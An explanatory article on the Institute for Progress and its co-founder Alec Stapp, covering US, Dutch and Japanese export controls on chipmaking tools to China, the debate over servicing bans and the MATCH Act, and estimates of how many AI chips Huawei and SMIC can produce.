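# Alec Stapp and the Institute for Progress on chipmaking-tool export controls and allied coordination

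## Alec Stapp, chipmaking tools and the rules on selling them to China

Alec Stapp is co-founder and co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C. IFP wants the United States and its allies to tighten their limits on China's ability to buy and maintain chipmaking tools, the machines used to make advanced computer chips. Policy papers call these tools semiconductor manufacturing equipment. A country without them cannot make its own AI chips in quantity. American, Dutch and Japanese companies build nearly all of the advanced ones, so a ban by one government works only where companies in the other two countries do not sell a substitute.

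Stapp trained as an economist and directed technology policy at the Progressive Policy Institute before he started IFP, according to IFP's *Alec Stapp* page. He and Caleb Watney launched the institute in January 2022 with the mission to "accelerate scientific, technological, and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future" (Stapp and Watney, 2022, *Progress is a policy choice*). It works on the organisation of science, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. IFP's *Team* page lists the Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its funders, and the institute takes no money from corporations or foreign governments. Stapp's own articles for IFP cover subjects such as permitting, biosecurity and immigration, and none is about chips.

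His colleagues do that writing. Saif Khan studied chipmaking tools at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). IFP's *Saif Khan* page also lists posts at the National Security Council and as counselor to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. Tim Fist, who directs IFP's emerging technology policy, came from an AI hardware company and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), according to IFP's *Tim Fist* page. Tao Burga, a technology fellow, worked on computing policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), according to IFP's *Tao Burga* page. Georgia Adamson, another technology fellow, came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and IFP's *Georgia Adamson* page lists her as now being a senior policy adviser at an AI centre inside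 the Commerce Department. The field is small, and CNAS, IAPS and CSIS also publish much of what outsiders know about how these rules work.

### How a chip is made, and on whose machines

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on thin disks of silicon called wafers. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. After a developer washes away part of the resist, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film below, and inspection machines check each layer for defects and alignment with the one beneath it. The fab repeats this cycle for layer after layer. According to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, and tools account for an estimated 70–80% of the $10–20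 billion cost of a new fab.

ASML, a Dutch company, leads in lithography, and its only large rivals are Nikon and Canon of Japan. Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes the machines that coat and develop the resist, and it also competes in etching and deposition. The three big American toolmakers are Applied Materials, strongest in deposition; Lam Research, strongest in etching; and KLA, which leads in inspection.

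China is a very large customer for all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* cites an analysis by the newspaper Nikkei in which Tokyo Electron drew more than 40% of its fiscal 2025 revenue from Chinese buyers. By the same analysis, China imported more than $42 billion of chip tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025.

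### EUV, immersion DUV and multipatterning

A lithography machine can print lines only so fine in a single exposure. Engineers estimate the limit with the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is the width of one line in an evenly spaced row of lines and gaps. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ accounts for the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

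The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). With air between the lens and the wafer, NA reaches about 0.93 and the limit is 52 nm. Immersion DUV machines put water in that gap, which raises NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, so their theoretical limit is about 10 nm even with a smaller NA of 0.33.

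Only ASML makes EUV machines. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. IAPS reports that ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years bringing the technology to market, and that one machine costs up to nearly $400 million. When CSIS surveyed China's lithography industry in early 2023, its leading firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had only reached the prototype stage with a dry 193 nm machine, and its DUV machines were more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese ones.

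A fab without EUV can still make finer features than the formula seems to allow by multipatterning, or printing one layer in several passes. For example, a chip of the "7 nm" generation needs wiring with roughly one line every 40 nm. (Such names are now only generation labels and don't correspond to any measurement on the chip.) An immersion machine cannot place lines closer together than about 72 nm in one exposure, so the fab first prints and etches every second line, 80 nm apart. It then coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by 40 nm and prints the lines in between. Tighter patterns need three or four passes.

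Each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of error. As an invented example, suppose that every pass ruins 1% of the chips on a wafer and that a design has ten critical layers. With one pass per layer, 0.99¹⁰ or about 90% of the chips survive those layers. With four passes per layer, 0.99⁴⁰ or about 67% survive. The fab does four times the work for about three-quarters as many good chips, so those layers cost more than five times as much per working chip. Multipatterning therefore lowers yield (the share of chips that work) and raises cost. It also uses more etching, deposition and inspection for each layer, which gives American and Japanese companies leverage over it that doesn't depend on lithography.

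CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes how SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, has nonetheless used immersion DUV and multipatterning to make 7 nm chips, including AI chips for Huawei.

### The legal instruments

BIS controls tool exports by requiring a licence, and rarely bans them outright. For the sales it wants to stop, it announces a "presumption of denial", which is nearly the same as a ban. The controls differ mainly in who needs the licence.

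An entity-based control applies to named companies or factories, such as those on BIS's Entity List. Huawei is on the list, so sellers need a licence to ship it even fairly ordinary equipment. A country-wide control covers sales of a type of machine to every buyer in a country. EUV machines are the clearest example, since no one in China may have one, whatever the stated use.

End-use controls fall between these and depend on what the buyer makes. CSIS's account of the 2022 rules gives the example of SMIC, whose 14 nm fabs faced a presumption of denial on all equipment, while its 28 nm fabs could keep buying general-purpose tools. BIS has continued to apply country-wide controls to tools that are useful only for advanced chips, and end-use or entity controls to the much longer list of tools used for both old and new chips. Because a buyer can move an etching machine from a line making older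 chips to one making advanced chips, the end-use and entity controls depend on knowing what happens inside Chinese fabs.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule applies American law to foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology to produce them. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, on the grounds that TSMC's factories used American equipment. Under the related *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made item normally comes under American law when US content exceeds 25% of its value, but BIS can set that threshold at zero.

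### From the EUV refusal to the 2024 rules

Export controls on chipmaking tools date from the Cold War, as IAPS notes, but the present effort to keep advanced tools from China started with EUV. In 2018 the Trump administration began pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV away from China, as CNAS (2026) recounts, and in 2019 the Dutch government stopped granting export licences. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The two governments dealt with each other directly, outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the forum of more than forty states that has coordinated such controls since 1996. Wassenaar works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new control.

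On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, and acted alone. BIS defined advanced chips as logic chips at 16 nm or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. It required licences for 11 types of tool that were useful only for making such chips and had no foreign substitute. Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial, while foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of South Korean companies, got case-by-case review. The restrictions covered components and advice as well as whole machines. The legal summary *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that the rule also applied to American citizens and companies if they "support" the production of certain chips in China. This affected servicing, because toolmakers keep engineers on site in their customers' fabs.

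Washington was taking a risk. CSIS judged that China would have needed decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In that case, American companies would have lost revenue and faced stronger competitors, with little effect on China. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join in late January 2023. Some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding", and the governments published no text, apparently to avoid provoking Chinese retaliation. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the agreement contained promises to restrict advanced lithography and not to sell China replacements for the American tools it could no longer buy.

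Each ally then wrote its own regulations. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 categories of chipmaking tool in July 2023, without naming China. The Dutch government required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines from September 2023 and extended the requirement to two older models a year later. These rules differ from the American ones in places, as McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation*.

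In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its rule with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, which added more types of tool and extended the licence requirement from China to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. For one class of lithography machine, it cut the *de minimis* threshold to zero, so a single American part was enough to bring a Dutch machine under American law. BIS also responded to 43 public comments. Many commenters shared the aim but warned that if the US acted alone, foreign companies would be pushed to "design out" American parts. BIS replied that it would keep seeking multilateral agreement but that its security concerns could not wait for it.

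The largest expansion came on 2 December 2024. BIS put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need beside their processors, under country-wide control, together with some of the tools for making it. It lengthened the list of general-purpose tools under end-use and entity-based control, with the stated purpose of making multipatterning harder. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List and extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to foreign-made tools that merely contain a chip made with American equipment, which CSIS points out could describe every chipmaking tool in the world.

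BIS then exempted the allies it most needed. The expanded rule does not apply to tools leaving a country that has equivalent controls, and BIS listed 33 such countries, including Japan and most of the European Union but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. ASML can therefore ship from the Netherlands under Dutch law, but it could not escape American law by moving production to Malaysia. IAPS illustrates the Foreign Direct Product Rule with a Japanese toolmaker that needs a BIS licence to sell to China, but since December 2024 that has been true only where the exemption does not apply. Officials told CSIS that the country-wide limit on immersion DUV tools began at the performance of ASML's Twinscan NXT:2000i, so it did not cover some older immersion machines.

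### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In September 2025 BIS removed the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix from a programme that had let them receive American equipment without individual licences, effective at the end of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The same month, BIS added 23 more Chinese entities to the Entity List and accused some of them of passing controlled tools to SMIC.

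BIS also issued the Affiliates Rule, which would have mattered more for tools than either step. The Entity List covers only the companies and subsidiaries that BIS names, so a listed firm can buy through an unlisted one. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links that extension to the same truce.

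In November 2026 BIS issued what Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists changes concerning Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres, chip exports to five more countries, and the checks that foundries must make on chip designers. None of them changes the rules on chipmaking tools. A bill called the MATCH Act would change those rules, but it was still before Congress in early December 2026, when Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported on European opposition to it.

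## The case for tighter controls on sales and servicing

Stapp's articles for IFP don't cover chips, though he may have commented on chipmaking tools in posts or interviews. So the published argument for tighter controls is the institute's, and people outside IFP worked out much of the detail.

IFP came to the subject gradually. In March 2025 it answered a White House request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. IFP wrote that access to AI chips was the largest American advantage over China in AI. It recommended that BIS exempt chips from new restrictions if they have safeguards against smuggling, such as location tracking, and that BIS restrict chips like Nvidia's H20, which are weaker at training AI models but good at running them. It also recommended that Congress give BIS more money and staff. IFP did not mention chipmaking tools, ASML or servicing, and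 it warned that broad chip bans could eventually push global supply chains away from American technology. Commenters had given BIS a similar warning about tool controls in 2023.

Seven months later, IFP did address chipmaking tools in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The paper mainly argues against selling China the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's best AI chip at the time, but in its last section IFP recommended barring all exports of immersion DUV machines to China. IFP also suggested working with allies to tighten country-wide limits on etching, deposition and inspection tools.

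IFP endorsed the MATCH Act when senators introduced it in April 2026. In a short statement included in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, IFP credited tool controls with maintaining the American lead in computing power and warned that gaps in those controls put that lead at risk. IFP did not specify the gaps. Saif Khan endorsed the bill separately, under his former government title.

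### From computing power to chipmaking tools

IFP's argument starts from the claim that AI capability depends on computing power. A country with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments, and serve more users with models that reason for longer. IFP concedes that China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States, generates several times as much electricity, and has in DeepSeek a company that matched American rivals in efficiency. Chip controls would achieve little if these strengths could make up for a shortage of chips. As evidence that they can't, IFP points out that Chinese technology companies keep naming the shortage as their main bottleneck. Feith (2026) likewise told the Senate banking committee that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale.

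China's shortage comes from both the quality and the number of chips it can make. In November 2025 McGuire put China's best AI chip at 20% of the processing power of the best American one, and calculated from company roadmaps that the figure would fall to 4% by the end of 2027. In June 2026 Feith projected a somewhat smaller gap, with Nvidia's best chips up to 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. A buyer can compensate for weak chips by using more of them. That takes more electricity, but CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) points out that China is adding energy sources very quickly. So the number of chips matters a great deal, and IFP estimated that Huawei's 2025 output was only 1–4% of American chip companies' output.

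The case also assumes that China cannot yet replace the foreign tools. Chinese toolmakers held 14% of their home market in 2023, according to McGuire. He judged that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90 nm chips, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. IFP cites one analyst who expected no meaningful Chinese market share in immersion DUV machines within ten years.

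China does show signs of progress, however. CNAS describes an immersion machine by the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng that SMIC is testing, and a reported Chinese prototype of an EUV machine that would not be commercially viable before 2030. IFP replies that a prototype is years away from a useful product. It points out that ASML sold its first commercial immersion machine in 2003, but TSMC began 7 nm production, using much better ones, only in 2018. I think this comparison supports IFP's argument less than it appears to.

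 ASML's timetable depended partly on what chipmakers wanted to buy, and a latecomer already knows that the design works.

If all this holds, controls on chips alone matter only until China can make enough chips itself. IFP therefore recommends chip controls to maximise the American lead in the short term and tool controls to maximise it in the long term. Rhodium Group's scenarios from December 2026 support the distinction. Rhodium estimates that, with chip controls strictly enforced, the United States would have 17 times China's computing power in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only five times if it grows well. These estimates don't show how far tool controls could limit production, since Chinese fabs already own many of the machines they need.

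Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. IFP's case is compatible with the first claim. It depends on tool controls delaying China longer than chip controls would alone, and long enough to justify the cost to American and allied companies. Critics add that controls may shorten the delay by giving Chinese toolmakers a protected market.

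### Sales to unlisted companies

Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who helped to draft the AI Action Plan, testified at the same House hearing as McGuire on 20 November 2025. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) said that the Dutch government lets ASML sell an older machine, the NXT:1980i, to certain Chinese firms for making older chips, and that the machines then go into stockpiles or onto more advanced production lines. The diversion is possible because the same machine can print 28 nm and 7 nm chips.

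McGuire gave the subcommittee examples of companies that the Entity List misses. Some unlisted fabs affiliated with Huawei stand across the street from listed ones. SMIC describes several new sites as 28 nm projects, but McGuire said evidence pointed to work on more advanced chips there. He also said that another company, GTX Semiconductor, exists to get around the restrictions on its listed parent. BIS can add such entities to the list one by one, but Chinese companies can create new ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that the buyer's corporate structure would no longer matter under a country-wide ban.

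The sales figures come largely from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). According to McGuire's summary of the findings, the three big American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of tools in 2024, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. State-owned firms accounted for 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue that year. China also bought 90 immersion DUV machines, or 70% of ASML's worldwide sales of them, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

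Five Chinese fabs under comprehensive American controls were among the top thirty customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. The sales weren't necessarily illegal, because Dutch and Japanese companies were following looser rules. The sales totals also don't identify which machines ended up making AI chips. McGuire inferred that most of the immersion machines had almost certainly gone to China's leading chipmakers. 2024 was also an unusual year because, by IFP's own account, Chinese buyers were stockpiling tools with state subsidies.

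The advocates disagree about how much to ban. IFP's clearest demand concerns immersion DUV. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, proposes defining the controlled machines by technical performance and denying them to all of China. McGuire would go much further and ban every tool that can process 300 mm wafers. Fabs make advanced chips only on wafers of that size, so his rule would leave little room for diversion. But most fabs making chips at 90 nm or below also use 300 mm wafers, so the ban would stop much of China's growth in ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

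McGuire counts that as a benefit. He cites a projection that China's share of world production of older chips will rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027, and he fears that Beijing could use that share as leverage. Ball raised the same danger but left the decision to Congress. The wider ban would also cost the toolmakers far more, because the major ones each earn about 40% of their revenue in China.

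### Components for Chinese toolmakers

A ban on finished machines has less effect if China can buy the parts and build its own. Chipmaking tools contain specialised vacuum pumps, power generators, gas-delivery units, optics and moving stages, and a handful of foreign companies make the best ones. Ball told the subcommittee that American and allied firms may still sell China even some components of EUV machines.

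BIS has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which blocks American companies from supplying them. According to McGuire, the allies have no equivalent rule and control only components specially designed for tools they already ban country-wide. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing vendors, so a Chinese company that loses an American supplier can turn to a Japanese one. McGuire wants BIS to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to all sales to Chinese toolmakers, with an exemption for allies that adopt the same controls.

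This gap matters for the premise that China can't replace foreign tools. Estimates of a ten-year lag come from a period when Chinese toolmakers could buy many foreign components. Losing that access might widen the lag, but the estimates are little help in judging how far China could get with its own parts.

### What servicing involves

China already has several hundred DUV machines, by AEI's count, and a ban on new sales would leave them running. CNAS reports that ASML's maintenance can extend a machine's life to as much as 30 years. Many advocates therefore care about servicing at least as much as sales, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the servicing clause the critical part of the bill.

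An immersion machine has to time its laser pulses to within a few trillionths of a second and keep successive patterns aligned to within a few nanometres while moving the wafer at high speed. Small errors accumulate as parts wear. Service engineers measure these errors, recalibrate the machine, replace worn parts, install software updates and trace faults, either in the fab or remotely.

American companies may not service any tool at an advanced Chinese fab, even an old or ordinary one. McGuire said they had stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at such fabs.

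The Dutch and Japanese rules are looser. Both governments bar sales of certain advanced tools to these fabs but allow sales of ordinary ones, which American companies may not supply. They also largely do not restrict servicing. Allied engineers therefore still work on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities, as McGuire told the subcommittee. ASML can maintain machines there that it could no longer sell to the same customer. Tokyo Electron can supply etching and deposition tools that do the same job as those Applied Materials and Lam Research must withhold.

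The Biden administration tried to change this through diplomacy. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 it was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold to China before the Dutch controls took effect. ASML was still servicing machines in China in December 2025, according to CNAS. The company could lose up to $9 billion in sales under the bill's ban on sales and servicing, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

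The difference in rules has moved business from American to allied companies. The House committee found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not freely supply, while their total Chinese revenue grew by 50%. Ball called this the worst of both worlds, because American companies lose the sales and China gets the technology anyway.

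McGuire proposed a way for BIS to act without new legislation. An existing rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone from servicing goods involved in an export violation. BIS could announce that the advanced Chinese fabs on its list have probably acquired tools illegally or used them to make banned chips. Any company in the world would then need a licence to service machines at those fabs, unless its own government had an equivalent rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have the United States first ask allies to deny such licences themselves.

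### How long unserviced machines would last

Some of the urgency about servicing comes from a claim that cutting it off would work within about a year. CNAS says that losing ASML's maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's immersion machines in a year, which is a much weaker claim than that they would stop. Its evidence is one unnamed expert's statement that ASML's tools need the company's maintenance about every six months, which doesn't establish when a machine would fail without it. McGuire thought that China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but he gave no date.

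According to McGuire, SMIC South, China's most advanced fab, lost all access to American technology after the American withdrawal but still expanded its capacity and improved its yields, which he attributes to allied tools and maintenance. This shows that a fab can survive the loss of one country's engineers when another country's suppliers can replace them. It is poor evidence about the effects of a joint cut-off, especially for immersion lithography, where ASML has almost no competition.

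Stockpiled parts would reduce the effect of the controls, although there is no good public count of how many Chinese fabs hold. The machines that Ball described as going into stockpiles also each contain a full set of spares, and fabs can strip broken machines for parts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a quarter of the working machines break down each year for want of a part. Without any spares, 42% would still be running after three years. If each stripped machine supplied enough parts to repair two others, 77% would still be running. Stripping works only when machines break down for different reasons, because machines that have all worn out the same laser component can't supply it to each other. Fabs would probably also have time to order parts, since the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to act.

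Local engineers could also do some of the repairs. CNAS implicitly accepts this when it argues that a cut-off would force China to divide its few lithography experts between maintaining old machines and developing new ones. That would still help the advocates' case, because engineers would be kept from developing replacements while they maintained ASML machines. But the possibility of local repairs suggests a gradual decline over several years, at a speed that depends on skills and inventories outsiders can't observe well.

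A servicing ban would probably affect advanced chips first. Multipatterning needs such precise alignment that a small error could ruin 7 nm chips on a machine that still prints 28 nm chips well enough. The ban could therefore reduce China's output of AI chips long before the machines stopped working.

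## How many AI chips SMIC and Huawei can make

The case for tool controls depends on how many AI chips China can make with the tools it has. Outsiders have to estimate this from factory capacity, and their estimates for 2026 range from 1–2% of American output to "millions" of advanced chips. Converting the estimates to the same unit removes most of this disagreement.

### From wafers to B300-equivalents

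Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, is a package of parts. It contains two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and eight stacks of HBM. A fab prints the dies, a memory company makes the stacks, and a packaging plant joins them. Output therefore depends on which part runs out first:

910Cs per year = the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8), minus packaging losses

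The research group Epoch AI puts each 910C die at about 665 mm², so a 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 of them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, assumed that Huawei would use at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month for Ascend chips. That makes about 19 million possible dies a year. (The study has this capacity producing "millions" of dies a month, but it must mean a year, since 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies even if every one works.)

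IFP cites yields of 5–20% for Ascend chips, compared with a likely 60–80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so most Ascend dies fail. At a 20% yield, Huawei would have 3.8 million working dies, enough for 1.9 million 910Cs, but at 5% it would have enough for only about 480,000.

Limited memory supply lowers the total further. IFP used a projection that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would produce 2.2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 275,000 910Cs. Even at the worst yield, Huawei would run out of memory before dies, and at the best yield, six of every seven working dies would go unused. IFP made no deduction for packaging losses. If one package in ten failed, wasting its eight stacks, the total would drop below 250,000.

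A Huawei 910C has about a fifth of the processing performance of an Nvidia B300, so 275,000 of them are equivalent to 55,000 B300s. Each 910C contains two dies, so it takes about ten Huawei dies to match one B300.

### IFP's estimates

In October 2025 IFP collected five estimates of Huawei's output that year, ranging from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents. It estimated American output at 3.67 million, which gives Huawei 1–4%. For 2026 it had two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg, and an American figure of 6.89 million:

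62,000 ÷ 6,890,000 = 0.9%

160,000 ÷ 6,890,000 = 2.3%

IFP rounds this to 1–2%. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) repeats both ranges but describes them as China's output, although they cover only Huawei. The October paper cites the brokerage Bernstein's estimate that all other Chinese AI chip designers together add another 50% to Huawei's output, which would raise the 2026 range to about 1.4–3.5%. IFP's argument still holds with this higher range, which is the right one for a claim about China.

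The American figure also comes from a model. IFP began with Nvidia's expected data-centre revenue and typical chip prices, which gave 2.31 million B300-equivalents for 2025. It then scaled this up using Nvidia's 63% share of the TSMC packaging capacity that nearly all American AI chips depend on. For 2026 it assumed that the installed stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3 times. The chips are counted as American because of who designs them, although TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

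The comparison also depends on which calculations are counted. Much of the B300's rated performance comes from calculations with 4-bit numbers, which the 910C can't do and which AI companies had barely begun to use for training. In October IFP estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. In December it recalculated the advantage as 21 times without 4-bit calculations and 49 times with them.

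Huawei's 2025 output is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make, because Huawei was using up foreign parts. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. China also acquired 13 million HBM stacks, 7 million of which Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls. Every teardown of a Huawei AI chip that IFP knew of had found TSMC dies and Korean memory, so IFP thought it possible that China had not yet made these chips in volume. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 to 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026 as the foreign memory ran out.

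### Many dies, few finished chips

In April 2026 AEI wrote that China's DUV machines would "almost certainly" be able to print millions of high-end dies that year. Its estimate is nearly the same as IFP's, though it sounds like a rebuttal. The specific figure AEI gives is Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies, which at ten dies per B300 is 160,000 B300-equivalents, the top of IFP's range. AEI puts China's present capacity at 1–2% of the American-led industry's.

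Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that the target also includes dies Huawei already had in inventory and relies on the company's internal yield estimates. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* puts the planned number of 910Cs at about 600,000. That many chips would need 4.8 million HBM stacks, more than twice what IFP expected CXMT to make.

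AEI reached its conclusion by counting machines. Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion DUV machines in 2024, each of which could make 2.4 million exposures a year running nonstop. A 7 nm wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and multipatterning repeats about a dozen of them. At 100 exposures per wafer, the 90 machines could process about 2 million wafers a year. By comparison, Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's total advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year.

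AEI's calculation is an upper bound because it does not account for downtime, shortages of other tools, or the many immersion machines that make older chips or memory. But it suggests that lithography does not currently limit China's AI chip output, which weakens the case for an immersion ban. Such a ban would mainly restrict growth in later years.

By July, AEI's Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) had gone further, writing in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* that Huawei was "on the cusp" of making advanced AI chips by the millions. This claim is about chips rather than dies, and it is much harder to support because a million 910Cs would need 8 million HBM stacks. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, about 15% of IFP's American figure, if all of China's advanced logic capacity went to them and there was enough memory. The memory shortage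 accounts for most of the gap between 15% and 1%.

Beijing apparently saw the problem the same way. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM in the 2025 trade talks but did not ask for lithography tools.

Tool controls still affect memory production, because CXMT needs equipment to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM. HBM makers drill vertical connections through each layer of a stack, and in September 2025 CXMT could still buy leading machines for that step from Japanese suppliers. BIS had not put CXMT on the Entity List. IFP says the older ASML machines that most Chinese buyers can still buy can also help make advanced HBM.

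### How the forecasts held up in 2026

The prediction that memory would be the bottleneck has held up well. CXMT started making HBM3E, a more advanced type of memory than IFP had assumed for 2026, but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported yields of only 20–30%. Stacking can easily push yields this low because every layer has to work. If a stack has twelve layers and each has a 90% chance of being good, only 28% of stacks work.

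In late November, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume yet, so CXMT has probably fallen short of the projected 2.2 million stacks.

Huawei could have made more chips than a count of CXMT's HBM stacks would allow if its own HBM comes from another factory or an old stockpile. Downing reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM but doesn't say where the memory comes from. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes it as a joint effort with CXMT.

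The prediction that SMIC would have capacity to spare looks weaker. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC may still be able to supply Huawei's AI chips, which was the question Patel and colleagues were asking, but other customers want the same production lines. The chip designer Cambricon was aiming for half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. Huawei also needs chips for its phones, and Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* reports that it has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin processors since 2023.

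SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, while similar chips at TSMC take about three. At that rate, a wafer started in May 2026 would not become finished chips until January 2027, so deliveries lag well behind estimates based on wafer capacity.

Huawei has found a way to get more working silicon from each wafer by making smaller dies. Its Ascend 950 generation uses dies of about 400 mm² instead of 665 mm², a change Epoch AI attributes to yield. Defects are scattered roughly at random, so the share of good dies drops exponentially as die area grows. If 20% of the large dies work, about 38% of the small ones would work at the same defect rate. A wafer would then produce about 54 good small dies instead of 16 good large ones, or roughly twice the area of working silicon.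 Forecasts based on the 910C leave out this gain, though smaller dies don't ease the memory constraint.

Less evidence is available on SMIC's 5 nm-class process. AEI repeats estimates from early 2025 that it would cost 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. SMIC's most prominent chip since then is a phone processor, the Kirin 9030 Pro. Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, describes it as the most advanced chip made in China when it launched in late 2025, with performance close to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Phone processors are much smaller than AI dies, so a process with acceptable yields for phone processors can still produce mostly defective AI chips.

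Revenue is the nearest substitute for a count of finished AI chips in 2026, which would be better evidence than any of these estimates. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. IFP calculated that Nvidia's proposed B30A, with half the performance of a B300 at about $22,500, would give 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the 910C. On those figures, Huawei chips matching the performance of one B300 cost about $130,000, and $12 billion buys about 92,000 B300-equivalents. That is 1.3% of IFP's American figure and falls between its two forecasts for Huawei. This estimate is rough, because Huawei's newer chips may offer more performance per dollar and the revenue may include more than chips, but output far outside IFP's range would be hard to reconcile with the revenue.

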